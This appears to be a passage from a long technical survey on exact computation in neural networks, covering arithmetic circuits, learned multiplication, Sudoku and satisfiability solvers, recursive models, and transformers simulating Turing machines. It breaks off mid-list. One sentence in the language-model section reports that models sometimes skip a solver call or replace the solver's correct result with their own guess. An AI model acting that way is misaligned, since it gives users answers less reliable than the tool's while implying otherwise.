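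AC0 circuits cannot multiply long numbers, because multiplication can be used to count the ones in a string. For example, 1011 × 1111 is 1,123,221, and the middle digit, 3, is the number of ones in 1011. This works for strings of any length if enough zeros are placed between the digits to keep the column sums from overlapping. An AC0 circuit for multiplication could therefore be used to compute parity, which AC0 circuits cannot do. Hard attention that copies from a single position cannot multiply long numbers either, for the same reason.

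Depth is thus no obstacle to either operation. However, the multiplication circuit does not translate directly into a fixed-size transformer, because it handles about $n^2$ digit products at once, while the transformer has only about $2n$ positions with a few numbers each. The circuit therefore does not settle whether a fixed-size transformer can multiply numbers of every length in a single pass without extra workspace.

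### Do small errors grow?

Yuan and colleagues' objection that symbolic rules jump abruptly applies to carries, since a column sum of 9 produces no carry and a sum of 10 produces one. They also say that errors compound over many steps. If one step has error $\varepsilon$ and each further step can magnify it by a factor $L$, they bound the error after $k$ steps by $L^k\varepsilon$. With $L=2$ and an initial error of one in a million, the bound passes 1 after 20 steps.

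The jump causes no difficulty as long as the inputs are whole numbers. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, use two ReLU units to test whether a whole number $z$ has reached a threshold $\theta$:

$$\max(0,\,z-\theta+1) - \max(0,\,z-\theta)$$

With $\theta=10$, this is exactly 0 up to 9 and exactly 1 from 10 on. It rises with a slope of 1 between 9 and 10, but no column sum falls there.

The compounding argument has a different weakness. $L^k\varepsilon$ is an upper bound, so it shows how large the error could get, not how large it does get. A network can also remove errors between steps. The function

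$$2\max(0,\,z-\tfrac14) - 2\max(0,\,z-\tfrac34)$$

is exactly 0 for every $z$ up to 1/4 and exactly 1 for every $z$ from 3/4. If each step computes its bits to within 1/4, the next step starts from exact bits, and the error after a million steps is no larger than after one. Rounding helps only within this margin. If a single step is off by more, it turns a slightly wrong bit into a completely wrong one.

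Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, tested this on multiplication with a cellular automaton like the one for parity. Two binary numbers of $n$ bits fill a grid in which cell $(i,j)$ holds the product $a_ib_j$. In each step, every value moves one cell diagonally towards the first column. Cells in the first column also resolve carries by keeping the remainder after division by 2 and passing the quotient to the next row. After about $n+2$ steps, the first column holds the answer. A network with 321 weights computes each cell's next value from the 3 × 3 block of cells around it and rounds the result.

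Wei trained it for 15 seconds on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then got every test right, with 50 random pairs at each larger size, up to 4,096 bits. A cell in the first column never holds more than 3, because it keeps at most 1, receives a carry of at most 1 and gets at most 1 from the diagonal. As with parity, the rule therefore has finitely many possible inputs, so it should work at every length. The weights stay the same as the numbers get longer, but the grid grows, reaching 33 million cells at 4,096 bits.

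A transformer with 6,625 weights also learned the single step perfectly on the training grids, as did the other architectures in Wei's comparison. They used the same procedure at test time, but all failed on larger grids. Wei attributes this to softmax weights, which depend on the size of the grid, so the learned step changes as the grid grows. An error within the margin on small grids can then exceed it.

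### What ordinary training finds

Random sums contain few long carries. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9, so a carry that reaches a column has a one in ten chance of passing through it, and a one in 100,000 chance of passing through five columns in a row. A network that handles only short carries therefore gets nearly all random sums right. The Neural GPU, a design from 2015, learned to add random binary numbers 100 times longer than those in training, but it failed on long carries in later tests.

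Trained transformers often learn something other than the schoolbook method. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024) examined a one-layer transformer trained to add. The model computed the digits in parallel streams, used different methods for different digit positions, and made large errors on one rare kind of sum. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes what large language models learn as a "bag of heuristics" and classifies individual neurons by the rule they follow. For example, it classifies a neuron that favours the answer 5 partly under a rule for results from 4 to 6. Such a rule covers a fixed list of answers, so it does not extend to longer numbers.

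Ordinary training can fail to produce a network that multiplies correctly, even at a fixed length. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the whole products. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between, which depend on the most digit products. A network with 12 layers did no better.

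Suitable weights do exist for the small network. Bai and colleagues first trained it with the intermediate steps written out, then removed these steps a few symbols at a time until only the question and answer remained. The trained network got every test product right. In its first layer, each head attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position. The second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer.

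The running sum $\hat c_k$ could be read much more accurately from this network's internal vectors than from the failed network's. Bai and colleagues therefore trained another copy without written steps, also training it to predict $\hat c_k$ at each digit. It reached 99% accuracy.

They conclude that ordinary training does not find dependencies between distant digits. Wei objects that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a row, since on the grid every step involves only neighbouring cells. But the two sets of experiments are compatible, because in both, training succeeded once it included intermediate values that the final answer does not reveal, either the running sum or the next state of the grid.

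A transformer must also find the digits that belong together. Position codes can help by giving digits with the same place value the same position number, as in the position coupling that Hanseul Cho and co-authors introduced in 2024. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that with such codes, special input formats and written steps, transformers can handle numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, but accuracy falls quickly beyond that.

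A transformer needs very few weights to add numbers of a single fixed length. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. By April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 weights and the smallest hand-written one had 10, and both passed every test. Many entries use a position code that repeats every 11 places. When both numbers have ten digits and a plus sign between them, digits with the same place value are 11 places apart, so they get the same code.

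*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a five-weight adder for ten-digit numbers in eight minutes. The adder passed all 10,010 tests, including ten difficult cases such as the longest carries, but there are $10^{20}$ possible pairs of ten-digit numbers. With eleven-digit numbers, the spacing between matching digits changes to 12, so the code no longer lines them up.

### Tests and guarantees

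Passing thousands of tests is weak evidence that a network computes exactly. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, trained transformers to decide whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct, using 150 networks each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. Training also supplied the correct sums and carries. All the networks passed checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers in training and up to 20,000 more in validation. On new pairs, 1 of the 150 networks for 8-bit numbers made errors, as did 10 for 10-bit numbers and 44 for 12-bit numbers.

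The faulty networks rarely failed on the same inputs. For 10 bits, the ten faulty networks had no errors in common, and random testing would need about three million examples for a 95% chance of finding an error in each.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also prove that the number of tests needed can grow exponentially with the length of the numbers. Two threshold gates are enough to check whether $a+b=z$. The first turns on if $a+b$ is greater than $z$, and the second accepts if $a+b$ is at least $z$ and the first is off. Adding a third gate can make the circuit accept every $b$ and $z$ when $a$ is one particular number. For $n$-bit numbers there are $2^n$ such faulty circuits, and each test can expose only the one built for its value of $a$. Someone who knows only that the circuit has at most three gates therefore needs at least $2^n$ tests to be certain that it is correct.

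A guarantee therefore has to come from the training method or from the network's internals. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) gets one from the training method. Its method breaks each algorithm into local rules, such as how to combine two bits or where to move a carry, and trains a two-layer network on one example per rule. Adding 10-bit numbers takes 40 training examples, although there are about a million possible inputs.

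The examples are vectors at right angles, which keeps the rules from interfering much. For infinitely wide networks, the theory gives the distribution of the outputs after training. The average output is positive where the correct bit is 1 and zero or negative where it is 0. A single network can still produce the wrong bit by chance, so Back de Luca and colleagues average the outputs of many networks and round after every step, as Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues later did for graph algorithms. Adding two 10-bit numbers this way takes 20 steps, and multiplying them takes 430.

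With enough networks, the whole calculation is correct for all inputs of the given length with probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of networks needed grows roughly as the square of the number of bits. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and training data that already contain the algorithm's rules. It covers only one length at a time because the network has separate inputs for each bit, so longer numbers require retraining.

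Papazov and colleagues remove the length limit by keeping the numbers outside the network, on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step the network reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. The network is a linear recurrent network with one unrestricted matrix for each symbol it can read, so it can represent any finite automaton.

The networks are trained on records of what a hand-written program reads, writes and does next. The records leave out the program's internal state, which the network has to work out. Papazov and colleagues used 250 such records for decimal addition, with numbers of at most three digits, and 10,000 for decimal multiplication, with numbers of at most five digits. The trained networks made every move correctly on numbers of 5,000 digits in addition and 1,000 in multiplication. The tests included numbers that repeat a single digit, on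 which the Neural GPU had failed.

Papazov and colleagues then turned the trained networks into ordinary programs. In one version of the network, the entries of each matrix are probabilities of moving from one state to another, so they could keep only the most likely move in each case. They proved that the resulting programs carry out the schoolbook algorithms and are therefore correct for numbers of any length. The proof for the networks themselves also relies on assumptions about numerical stability, which they checked by experiment.

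### Writing the weights directly

A programmer can also set the weights without any training. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers. C-RASP is a later language based on the same idea. In 2023 David Lindner and co-authors built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The resulting networks are small, run only the compiled program, and lack the normalization layers of real language models.

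*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) gives an example that shows where the margins lie. Its two-layer transformer finds the smallest prime factor of any number up to 99,999. In the first layer, attention weights in the ratio 10,000 : 1,000 : 100 : 10 : 1 turn five digits into a single number $n$. One unit for each of the 65 primes $p$ up to 316 then computes

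$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + 10^4(\cos(2\pi n/p) - 1)\big)$$

which is 1 if $p$ divides $n$. Otherwise $n/p$ is at least 1/313 away from a whole number, and the formula gives 0. Larger numbers would need more units and a sharper function.

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) builds a calculator into two already trained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 with 3 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion, without using training examples. The circuits add 1,140 numbers to each of Granite's internal vectors and 2,555 to each of Qwen's, which originally have 2,560. The new weights work on these extra numbers and barely affect the original ones. In Granite, the first 11 layers detect an arithmetic problem and bring matching digits together, the next 19 do the calculation, and the last ten turn the result into output symbols.

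The main difficulty is normalization. Before each layer, the model divides every vector by its size, which varies by a factor of more than 250, so a digit 7 may become almost any small number. Sah's circuit therefore stores a constant 1 next to each digit. Normalization shrinks both by the same factor, so their ratio is still 7. A feed-forward layer cannot divide directly, but it can closely approximate the ratio by summing many units whose scales are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis.

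The thresholds for carries are 9.5, 19.5 and so on, which makes each carry exact if the error is below 0.5. With 32-bit numbers, Sah proves that the error is below 0.15 for column sums of up to 81. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. In this format, the worst-case error can exceed 0.5 for column sums above 28.

On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, Granite's circuit produced the right digits in 99.17% of cases with bfloat16 arithmetic and 100% with 32-bit arithmetic. Qwen's reached 100% with both. Sah also tested the models after fine-tuning (further training) on 12,800 arithmetic examples. The table compares the accuracy of the original, fine-tuned and circuit-equipped models. The circuits scored slightly lower in this comparison.

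| Version of the model | Granite 4.2 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| With the circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen worse, so the fine-tuned model is a weak baseline. The gap is little evidence of how well longer or better training would work.

Chawla and Dhiman avoided the precision problem by training a small story-writing network to use only whole-number sums that bfloat16 can handle exactly. They then copied the network into 40 layers added to a Qwen model. In their tests, the copy produced the same characters as the original.

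Sah's calculators accept numbers of at most six digits, and they multiply only when the two factors have at most seven digits in total, for example four and three. On longer inputs, the circuit stays inactive and the language model answers without it. Sah's compiler can build versions for more digits, but they add about 2,200 numbers to each vector for nine digits and 7,000 for eighteen. Longer inputs also need a larger network in the circuit construction of Kratsios and colleagues.

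## Sudoku and logical satisfiability: meeting many constraints at once

Long addition and breadth-first search always have a definite next step, but for some problems an exact algorithm may have to make a choice and undo it later. In a constraint satisfaction problem, a set of unknowns must take values that together meet every condition on a list. In Sudoku, the unknowns are the empty cells of a 9 × 9 grid, and every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once.

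The exact method combines propagation, which draws forced conclusions, with backtracking search, which makes guesses and undoes the wrong ones. A 4 × 4 grid with 2 × 2 boxes and the digits 1 to 4 is enough to show both. The table shows three starting digits in bold and, for every empty cell, the digits that its row, column and box still allow.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
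| Row 1 | **1** | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | **4** |
| Row 3 | 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | any | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Row 4 | **4** | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |

The method repeats three steps:

1. Propagate: fill every cell that has only one candidate left, and update the candidates of the other cells.
2. Guess: if no such cell remains, save the grid, choose an empty cell and try one of its candidates.
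3. Backtrack: if some cell has no candidate left, restore the saved grid and try the next candidate.

In this grid every empty cell has at least two candidates, so the method must guess. Suppose it tries a 2 in row 1, column 2. Columns 3 and 4 of that row can then hold only a 3, but the row cannot contain two 3s. The method restores the grid and tries a 3, which fails because both cells would need a 2. A 4 works, and after three more guesses the rows are 1423, 2314, 3142 and 4231.

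Guessing in the cell with the fewest candidates usually saves work. *DIVE* (2026), a paper on written skills for language models, includes this rule in its Sudoku instructions. Here the search would start in row 1, column 3, where either digit works, and the 4 in column 2 would follow by propagation. The choice of cell affects only the speed. The search tries every candidate before it reports failure, so it finds a solution if one exists, as *G-RRM* (2026) notes. If every branch fails, there is no solution.

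The example has more than one solution, since swapping all the 2s and 3s gives another. A 4 × 4 puzzle with a single solution would not have illustrated guessing. Gao and Huang (2026), in *What must be built in?*, checked all 13.6 million such puzzles by computer and found that propagation alone solves every one. Hard 9 × 9 puzzles require guesses or more complex deduction rules.

Logical satisfiability is the same kind of problem with true-or-false unknowns. Take the formula "(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or c)". If a is false, the first condition requires b to be true and the second requires it to be false. So a must be true, and the third condition then requires c to be true. When a branch fails, modern solvers also add a new condition that rules out the cause of the failure. In this example, the new condition is "a". A 9 × 9 Sudoku translates directly into satisfiability, with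 729 unknowns, one for each combination of cell and digit, and 324 constraints, each of which requires exactly one of nine unknowns to be true.

### Easy to check, hard to solve

A constant-depth circuit can check a completed Sudoku grid by comparing every pair of cells in the same row, column or box at once. This takes only AND, OR and NOT gates, so the check is in AC0. Finding a solution appears to be much harder. Satisfiability and Sudoku on grids of arbitrary size are NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either would give one for every problem in NP. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) chose Sudoku as their test case in *Position* because of this gap between checking and solving.

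A fixed-size transformer that solved either problem in a single pass would put it in TC0, and so prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, so they would expect every such transformer to fail on some large inputs, but no one has proved that a successful one is impossible. *Structural Complexity of One-Factor Sparse Portfolio Selection* (2026) is typical of current results. It shows that AC0 circuits cannot solve one NP-complete problem about choosing investments, but no one has proved the same for general circuits of polynomial size.

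Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as feeling, in late November 2026, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would settle the question for transformers and for networks that repeat their layers a polynomial number of times, because both run in polynomial time. A proof that P = NP would leave the question open for a single pass, since TC0 may be smaller than P.

A recurrent network of fixed size cannot check even one row if the row can have any length, and the proof needs no conjecture. After the first 50 numbers of a 100-number row, the network's state must record which of about $10^{29}$ possible sets it has read, and the number of possible sets grows without limit as rows get longer.

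No known exact method is always fast either. Backtracking can take exponentially many steps as the grid grows, and solving times vary widely even among 9 × 9 puzzles. Tdoku, a specialized solver, takes about 2.7 microseconds on a typical puzzle and 42 on the hardest, according to Kong and colleagues. In *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (2026), a general-purpose optimization program finished all but 1,131 of 32,000 puzzles within one second, all but nine within a minute, and the rest within five minutes.

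An exact solver and a network with a fixed number of steps differ in what they guarantee, not in speed. Any grid the solver returns is correct, but it may run out of time and return nothing, whereas the network always returns a grid that may be wrong.

None of this theory limits ordinary Sudoku, because the 9 × 9 grid has a fixed size, and Kratsios and colleagues proved that an exact network always exists for inputs of fixed size. The important questions for 9 × 9 puzzles are whether training finds such a network and how anyone could know that it has.

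### Learning Sudoku from examples

In 2018 Rasmus Berg Palm, Ulrich Paquet and Ole Winther introduced recurrent relational networks. Each Sudoku cell has a vector and exchanges messages with the cells in its row, column and box. The same small network computes the messages in every round, and training penalizes wrong digits after each one. The network did well on puzzles like the 216,000 in its training data.

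SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and co-authors introduced in 2019, learns logical conditions instead of messages. It builds on MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many such conditions as possible. True-or-false values cannot change gradually, so SATNet replaces them with vectors that can, which lets training adjust the conditions step by step. At the end it rounds the vectors back to digits, which can break a Sudoku rule.

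SATNet solved 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 starting digits, the range it had trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. AKOrN, a 2025 network that simulates coupled oscillators, reached 89.5% on the harder puzzles, but it had to make 4,096 attempts at each puzzle, running 128 steps per attempt, and choose among the results. Kong and colleagues cite these figures, which come from earlier papers, as evidence that the networks learned regularities of the training puzzles and not the rules.

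### One small network, applied many times

A different line of work increases the number of steps without adding weights. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and co-authors published in 2025, has two recurrent modules. The fast module runs for several steps before each update of the slow one, and the slow module produces the answer. Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced both modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which alternately updates a scratch state and an answer state. In one common configuration, it goes through 42 layers in each of 16 steps, for a total of 672 layers using the weights of two.

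Both models trained on only 1,000 puzzles, plus variants made using symmetries such as relabelling the digits. Their main test was Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. HRM solved 55.0% of them and TRM 87.4%, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). That paper merges TRM's two states into one. An earlier, simpler merger had lowered the score to 71.9%, but the new version beats TRM by 3.8 points when comparing each model's best score.

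The repetition accounts for much of this success. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a network that fills 48 blank cells at once. It completed 0.4% of boards with a single solution when applied once before answering, and 97.9% when applied ten times.

On boards with several solutions, repetition helps less. In the 4 × 4 example, columns 3 and 4 of row 1 can each hold a 2 or a 3. If a network chooses both digits simultaneously and independently, it picks the same digit twice half the time, even if its probabilities are perfect. Filling the cells one after another removes this error, but more repetition does not.

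Training also has to teach a step that is useful to repeat. Gao and Huang trained small networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, on 4 × 4 puzzles. One network learned to fill only the cells that a single round of propagation settles, and a hand-written loop fed its result back in. It solved 98.7% of new puzzles. The same loop solved 69% with a network trained on complete solutions. A third network, which received a target for every round but had to run the loop internally, also solved 69%, although a version of it without spikes came within six percentage points of the first network.

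Several analyses question what the larger models have learned. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) cites follow-up work that attributes much of HRM's performance to data augmentation and to a training method that corrects the answer after many intermediate steps. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) tests HRM on puzzles with only one empty row or one empty cell. The model often found the right answer and then moved away from it, and its answer stayed stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. Sometimes it never reached the solution to a puzzle with one empty cell. An exact algorithm always solves such a puzzle, because propagation fills the cell in one step.

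Relabelling the digits, for example by exchanging every 4 and 7, does not change a puzzle's logic, but it can change whether TRM solves it. In *Speed is Confidence* (2026), a version with about 86% accuracy retried the 2,037 puzzles it had failed, each under eight relabellings, and solved 1,820 of them at least once. For Sudoku, a simple check of the rules is enough to pick out the valid grid from the eight answers, though the paper treats this choice as something the model must learn.

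### Failures that break the rules

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, tested whether TRM can solve the puzzles it fails if it runs longer. They ran three publicly available trained versions for 512 steps instead of 16, with the same weights. The 1,000 test puzzles came from a list of the hardest ones that players had collected on a forum. Tdoku backtracks at least 25 times on half of them.

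| Version of TRM | Solved within 16 steps | Solved within 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
| With attention, first version | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| With attention, second version | 52.1% | 72.6% |
| With feed-forward layers in place of attention | 74.4% | 91.9% |

Many of the failures were therefore unfinished computations. Extra repetitions made Yang and colleagues' graph network predict connections that did not exist, but TRM almost always kept a solution once it had found one. The version without attention lost none of its 919 solutions. The first attention version temporarily lost 16 of its 875 but recovered them all.

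The puzzles that are hard for the networks also differ from those that are hard for an exact solver. Tdoku needed a median of 20 backtracks on the puzzles that the first attention version never solved, compared with 27 on those that version solved within 16 steps. The network therefore probably does not carry out a search like Tdoku's, where harder puzzles take longer.

In a separate 16-step test, the second attention version solved 531 of 1,000 puzzles. The other 469 boards were complete but broke the rules, so checking them against the rules would have caught every failure. TRM normally fills each cell with its highest-scoring digit, independently of the other cells. Krishna and colleagues instead kept the few highest-scoring digits for each cell and ran a backtracking search over them.

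| Digits kept per cell | Puzzles solved | Positions searched, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 531 | 59 |
| 2 | 533 | 59 |
| 3 | 537 | 659 |
| 4 | 754 | 9,304 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 16,049 |

With four digits per cell, the search solved 223 more puzzles than the network alone. This result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the number four using the same 1,000 puzzles. The search also solves every puzzle when all nine digits are allowed and the network plays no part (last row), which is another reason for caution about the gain. The network's suggestions save some searching on the hardest cases, but in 246 puzzles they exclude the correct digit for at least one cell, so the search cannot solve them.

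### Training the network to search

Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, built the exact method's structure into a network's training. Their model does not revise a finished answer. It works on the list of remaining candidates, as a person with a pencil might, and learns to remove the impossible ones:

1. A transformer with four layers, repeated 16 times, receives the 729 possible combinations of cell and digit and gives each remaining one a confidence.
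2. The procedure removes every candidate with a confidence below about 0.1.
3. If several candidates remain in some cells, it picks one of these cells at random and fixes it to the likeliest digit.
4. If a cell has no candidates left, or the network signals a contradiction, it abandons the attempt and starts again from the original puzzle.

Removing a correct candidate is worse than keeping a wrong one, because it puts the true solution out of reach. Davis and colleagues therefore weighted that error eight times as heavily in training. They also trained the network on half-solved grids from its own attempts, so that the training grids were the same kind as those it would process in use.

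They tested their network on all 422,786 puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme and tested publicly available versions of HRM and TRM on random samples of those puzzles. The TRM version is a reproduction that scores lower than the original.

| Network | Weights | Solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| TRM | 5 million | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| Davis and colleagues' network, up to 1,000 rounds of search | 0.8 million | 99.988% | 0.0003% |
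| The same network, up to 10,000 rounds | 0.8 million | 99.999% | 0.0003% |

The network trained on 1,000 puzzles in 13 minutes on one graphics processor. Across three training runs, it gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts, and in almost all its other failures it ran out of rounds and gave no answer. Repetition also matters. With one pass through the layers instead of 16, and half the usual training, the network solved only 48% of the puzzles, though it still gave no wrong answers.

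More searching cannot make this network exact. From one round to 10,000, the share of unsolved puzzles fell from 75% to 0.0025%, but wrong answers rose from about one per million to ten per million, because each further guess adds another chance that a faulty deduction goes undetected. Combining 15 separately trained networks and requiring three to agree solved every test puzzle. Agreement does not prove an answer correct, however, because on three puzzles two or three of the networks returned the same wrong grid.

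Davis and colleagues also tested sizes not seen in training, using a puzzle made of hexagons with six cells each. A network trained on puzzles of six to eight hexagons solved 99.4% of those with nine or ten and gave wrong answers on 0.2%. After training on only four to six hexagons, it solved 77% of puzzles with seven to ten and gave wrong answers on 16%. The learned deductions therefore carry over to slightly larger puzzles, but not reliably beyond that. Backtracking with the exact rules is correct for puzzles of any size.

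Other methods repair complete assignments instead of narrowing down candidates. *Search-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models for Constrained Generation* (2026) describes a network that proposes values for all the unknowns in a Sudoku or a satisfiability formula, combined with a search guided by the number of broken rules. For Sudoku, each move changes one digit, and the score counts repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes. A score of zero means the grid is valid, but this kind of search may get stuck above zero. Simulated annealing, an older method that also starts from a full grid and changes it bit by bit, solved as few as 30% of the hardest 25 × 25 grids in a 2007 study that Kong and colleagues cite. A search that only repairs complete assignments also cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

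### Learning the rules and leaving the search to a solver

A network can also learn the rules while an exact program does the solving. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, trained a network to output a table of penalties for each pair of cells. The table has a row and a column for each digit, and a very high penalty forbids a combination. For two cells in the same row of the grid, a correct table forbids the nine combinations with equal digits and allows all the others. An exact solver then finds the grid with the lowest total penalty.

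Calling the solver during training would be slow, so Defresne and colleagues trained the tables to predict each digit of a solved grid from the other digits. A simple version fails to learn all the rules. The other eight digits in a row already determine the missing one, so the tables can predict it without the column and box rules. Defresne and colleagues therefore ignore a random selection of cells at each training step. The rest of the row then often leaves several digits possible, and the column and box rules improve the prediction.

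With an exact solver at the end, this method solved 100% of hard Sudoku puzzles, even after training on few examples, and 100% of puzzles with several solutions. The form of the result matters more than the test score, because the rules are in tables that a person can read. Anyone can check that the tables exclude equal digits for the 810 pairs of cells, out of 3,240, that share a row, column or box, and exclude nothing for the rest. If they do, the solver is correct on every 9 × 9 puzzle, including untested ones.

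The solver can still take exponential time on large problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids a search at run time by processing the conditions in advance. It combines them until they determine, for each unknown in a fixed order, which values still allow the remaining unknowns to be filled. A final network layer then goes through the unknowns in that order and raises the best allowed value above the others, so the output always meets the stated conditions. However, the number of combined conditions can grow exponentially in the worst case.

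On Sudoku, the layer got 66% of boards completely right, against 25% for the best competing method that works at this scale. If a puzzle has a unique solution, any board that meets every rule and keeps all the true starting digits must be right. The 34% of boards with errors therefore suggest that the stated conditions did not determine the board. This kind of guarantee covers only the conditions that someone supplies.

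### Language models

Language models do worse on Sudoku than small specialized networks. In a 2025 benchmark, GPT-5 solved 33% of 100 challenging Sudoku variants. In 2026 tests by Davis and colleagues, frontier models that reason in text solved 44% to 68% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, but 96% to 100% of the much easier hexagon puzzles. As puzzles get harder, typical errors include repeated digits, misread starting digits and incomplete grids, according to *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026).

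Repeated digits suggest that the models not only run out of time to search but also fail to keep track of the grid. Keeping track is harder after a model abandons a guess, because the abandoned digits remain in the text. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) addresses this by training a model to solve 4 × 4 puzzles with three commands: write the next grid, go back to an earlier one, or declare the puzzle finished. A separate program checks each grid, and the invalid branches become training examples of when to go back.

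A model with a code interpreter can call an exact solver, and its final answer is then as reliable as the call. Kong and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes skip the call, translate the problem incorrectly, or replace a correct result with their own guess.

### Does certified correctness need a symbolic part?

Kong and colleagues conclude that networks should not solve such problems alone if people can write down the rules, checking an answer takes little computation compared with solving, and breaking a rule has serious consequences. In the design they propose, a network suggests a solution and a program checks it. If the check fails, the network tries again with a list of the broken rules, and after a set number of attempts an exact solver takes over. Every answer has either passed the check or come from the solver, so it is correct however unreliable the network is. They stress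 that a user cannot tell from 99.9% accuracy on a collection of puzzles whether the answer to a particular puzzle is right.

Some of their supporting arguments are weaker than this one. They cite a theorem for the claim that a network approximating any computable function must be wrong on some inputs. Taken literally, this conflicts with the recurrent networks that compute parity or compose permutations correctly at every length. They also argue that combining a network with a solver is efficient, but by their own figures the solver alone would be faster for Sudoku in digital form. The network takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, while Tdoku takes at most about 0.04. The combination makes sense if the puzzle comes as a photograph, or if the network's suggestions shorten a search that would otherwise take very long.

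They also say that a purely neural system would refute them if it broke the rules in less than 1% of cases on a benchmark fixed in advance and different from its training data. The system may not use a solver, a checker or built-in rules. The network of Davis and colleagues comes close, with 0.2% wrong answers on hexagon puzzles larger than any in its training. But nobody fixed that benchmark in advance, the 16% error rate after training on smaller puzzles is far above 1%, and the hand-written loop of guesses and restarts makes it debatable whether the system is purely neural.

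A low error rate would not answer the argument about individual puzzles in any case. The best reply is that certification does not require anything other than a network. A small one can check a 9 × 9 grid exactly. For each of the 324 constraints $u$, let $s_u$ be the number of its nine unknowns that are true, which should be 1. The network computes

$$\sum_{u=1}^{324}\Big[\max(0,\,s_u-1)+\max(0,\,1-s_u)\Big]$$

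with 648 ReLU units. The result is exactly 0 if the grid meets every rule and at least 1 if it does not, and a few more units can check that the starting digits are unchanged. Adding this check to the network of Davis and colleagues would turn its wrong answers on Sudoku-Extreme into missing ones, because each of those puzzles has only one valid solution.

The check is trustworthy because someone knows what every weight does, not because it runs outside a network. We could trust a trained network in the same way if someone proved what it computes, as Papazov and colleagues did after turning their arithmetic networks into programs. Under Kong and colleagues' definitions, however, a network with the rules written into its weights is no longer purely neural. Their practical advice therefore still holds, but the distinction should depend on whether anyone has established which rules a machine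 follows, rather than on the type of machine.

Checking a completed grid can prove that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every puzzle or formula that has no solution. An exact solver can establish that no solution exists by exhausting the possibilities, and it can record its steps for a separate program to check. If a network stops after 10,000 rounds without finding a solution, one may still exist.

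## Writing out intermediate steps: can a transformer run any algorithm?

Most of the limits on transformers described so far apply to a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A language model that writes text before it answers makes a new pass for every token, and in each pass it can attend to everything it has already written. The weights stay the same, but the number of consecutive steps and the amount of memory grow with the length of the text.

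### The text as a Turing machine's tape

A Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that stands at one cell, and a state from a finite list. At every step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a finite table. The entry gives the symbol to write, the next state and which way to move the head. With enough tape and time, a Turing machine can run any algorithm.

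Adding 1 to a binary number needs only one working state, "carry". If the head reads a 1, the machine writes a 0, moves right and stays in that state. If the head reads a 0 or an empty cell, the machine writes a 1 and stops. With the units digit first, 1101 stands for 1 + 2 + 8 = 11.

| Step | State | Head at cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0101 |
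| 2 | carry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0001 |
| 3 | carry | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0011 |

The result, 0011, stands for 4 + 8 = 12. A transformer can run the machine by writing a few tokens per step, without ever copying the whole tape. To continue, it needs three things:

1. The state is in the last step it wrote, a fixed distance back.
2. The head's position follows from the number of moves to the right minus the number of moves to the left, which attention can count.
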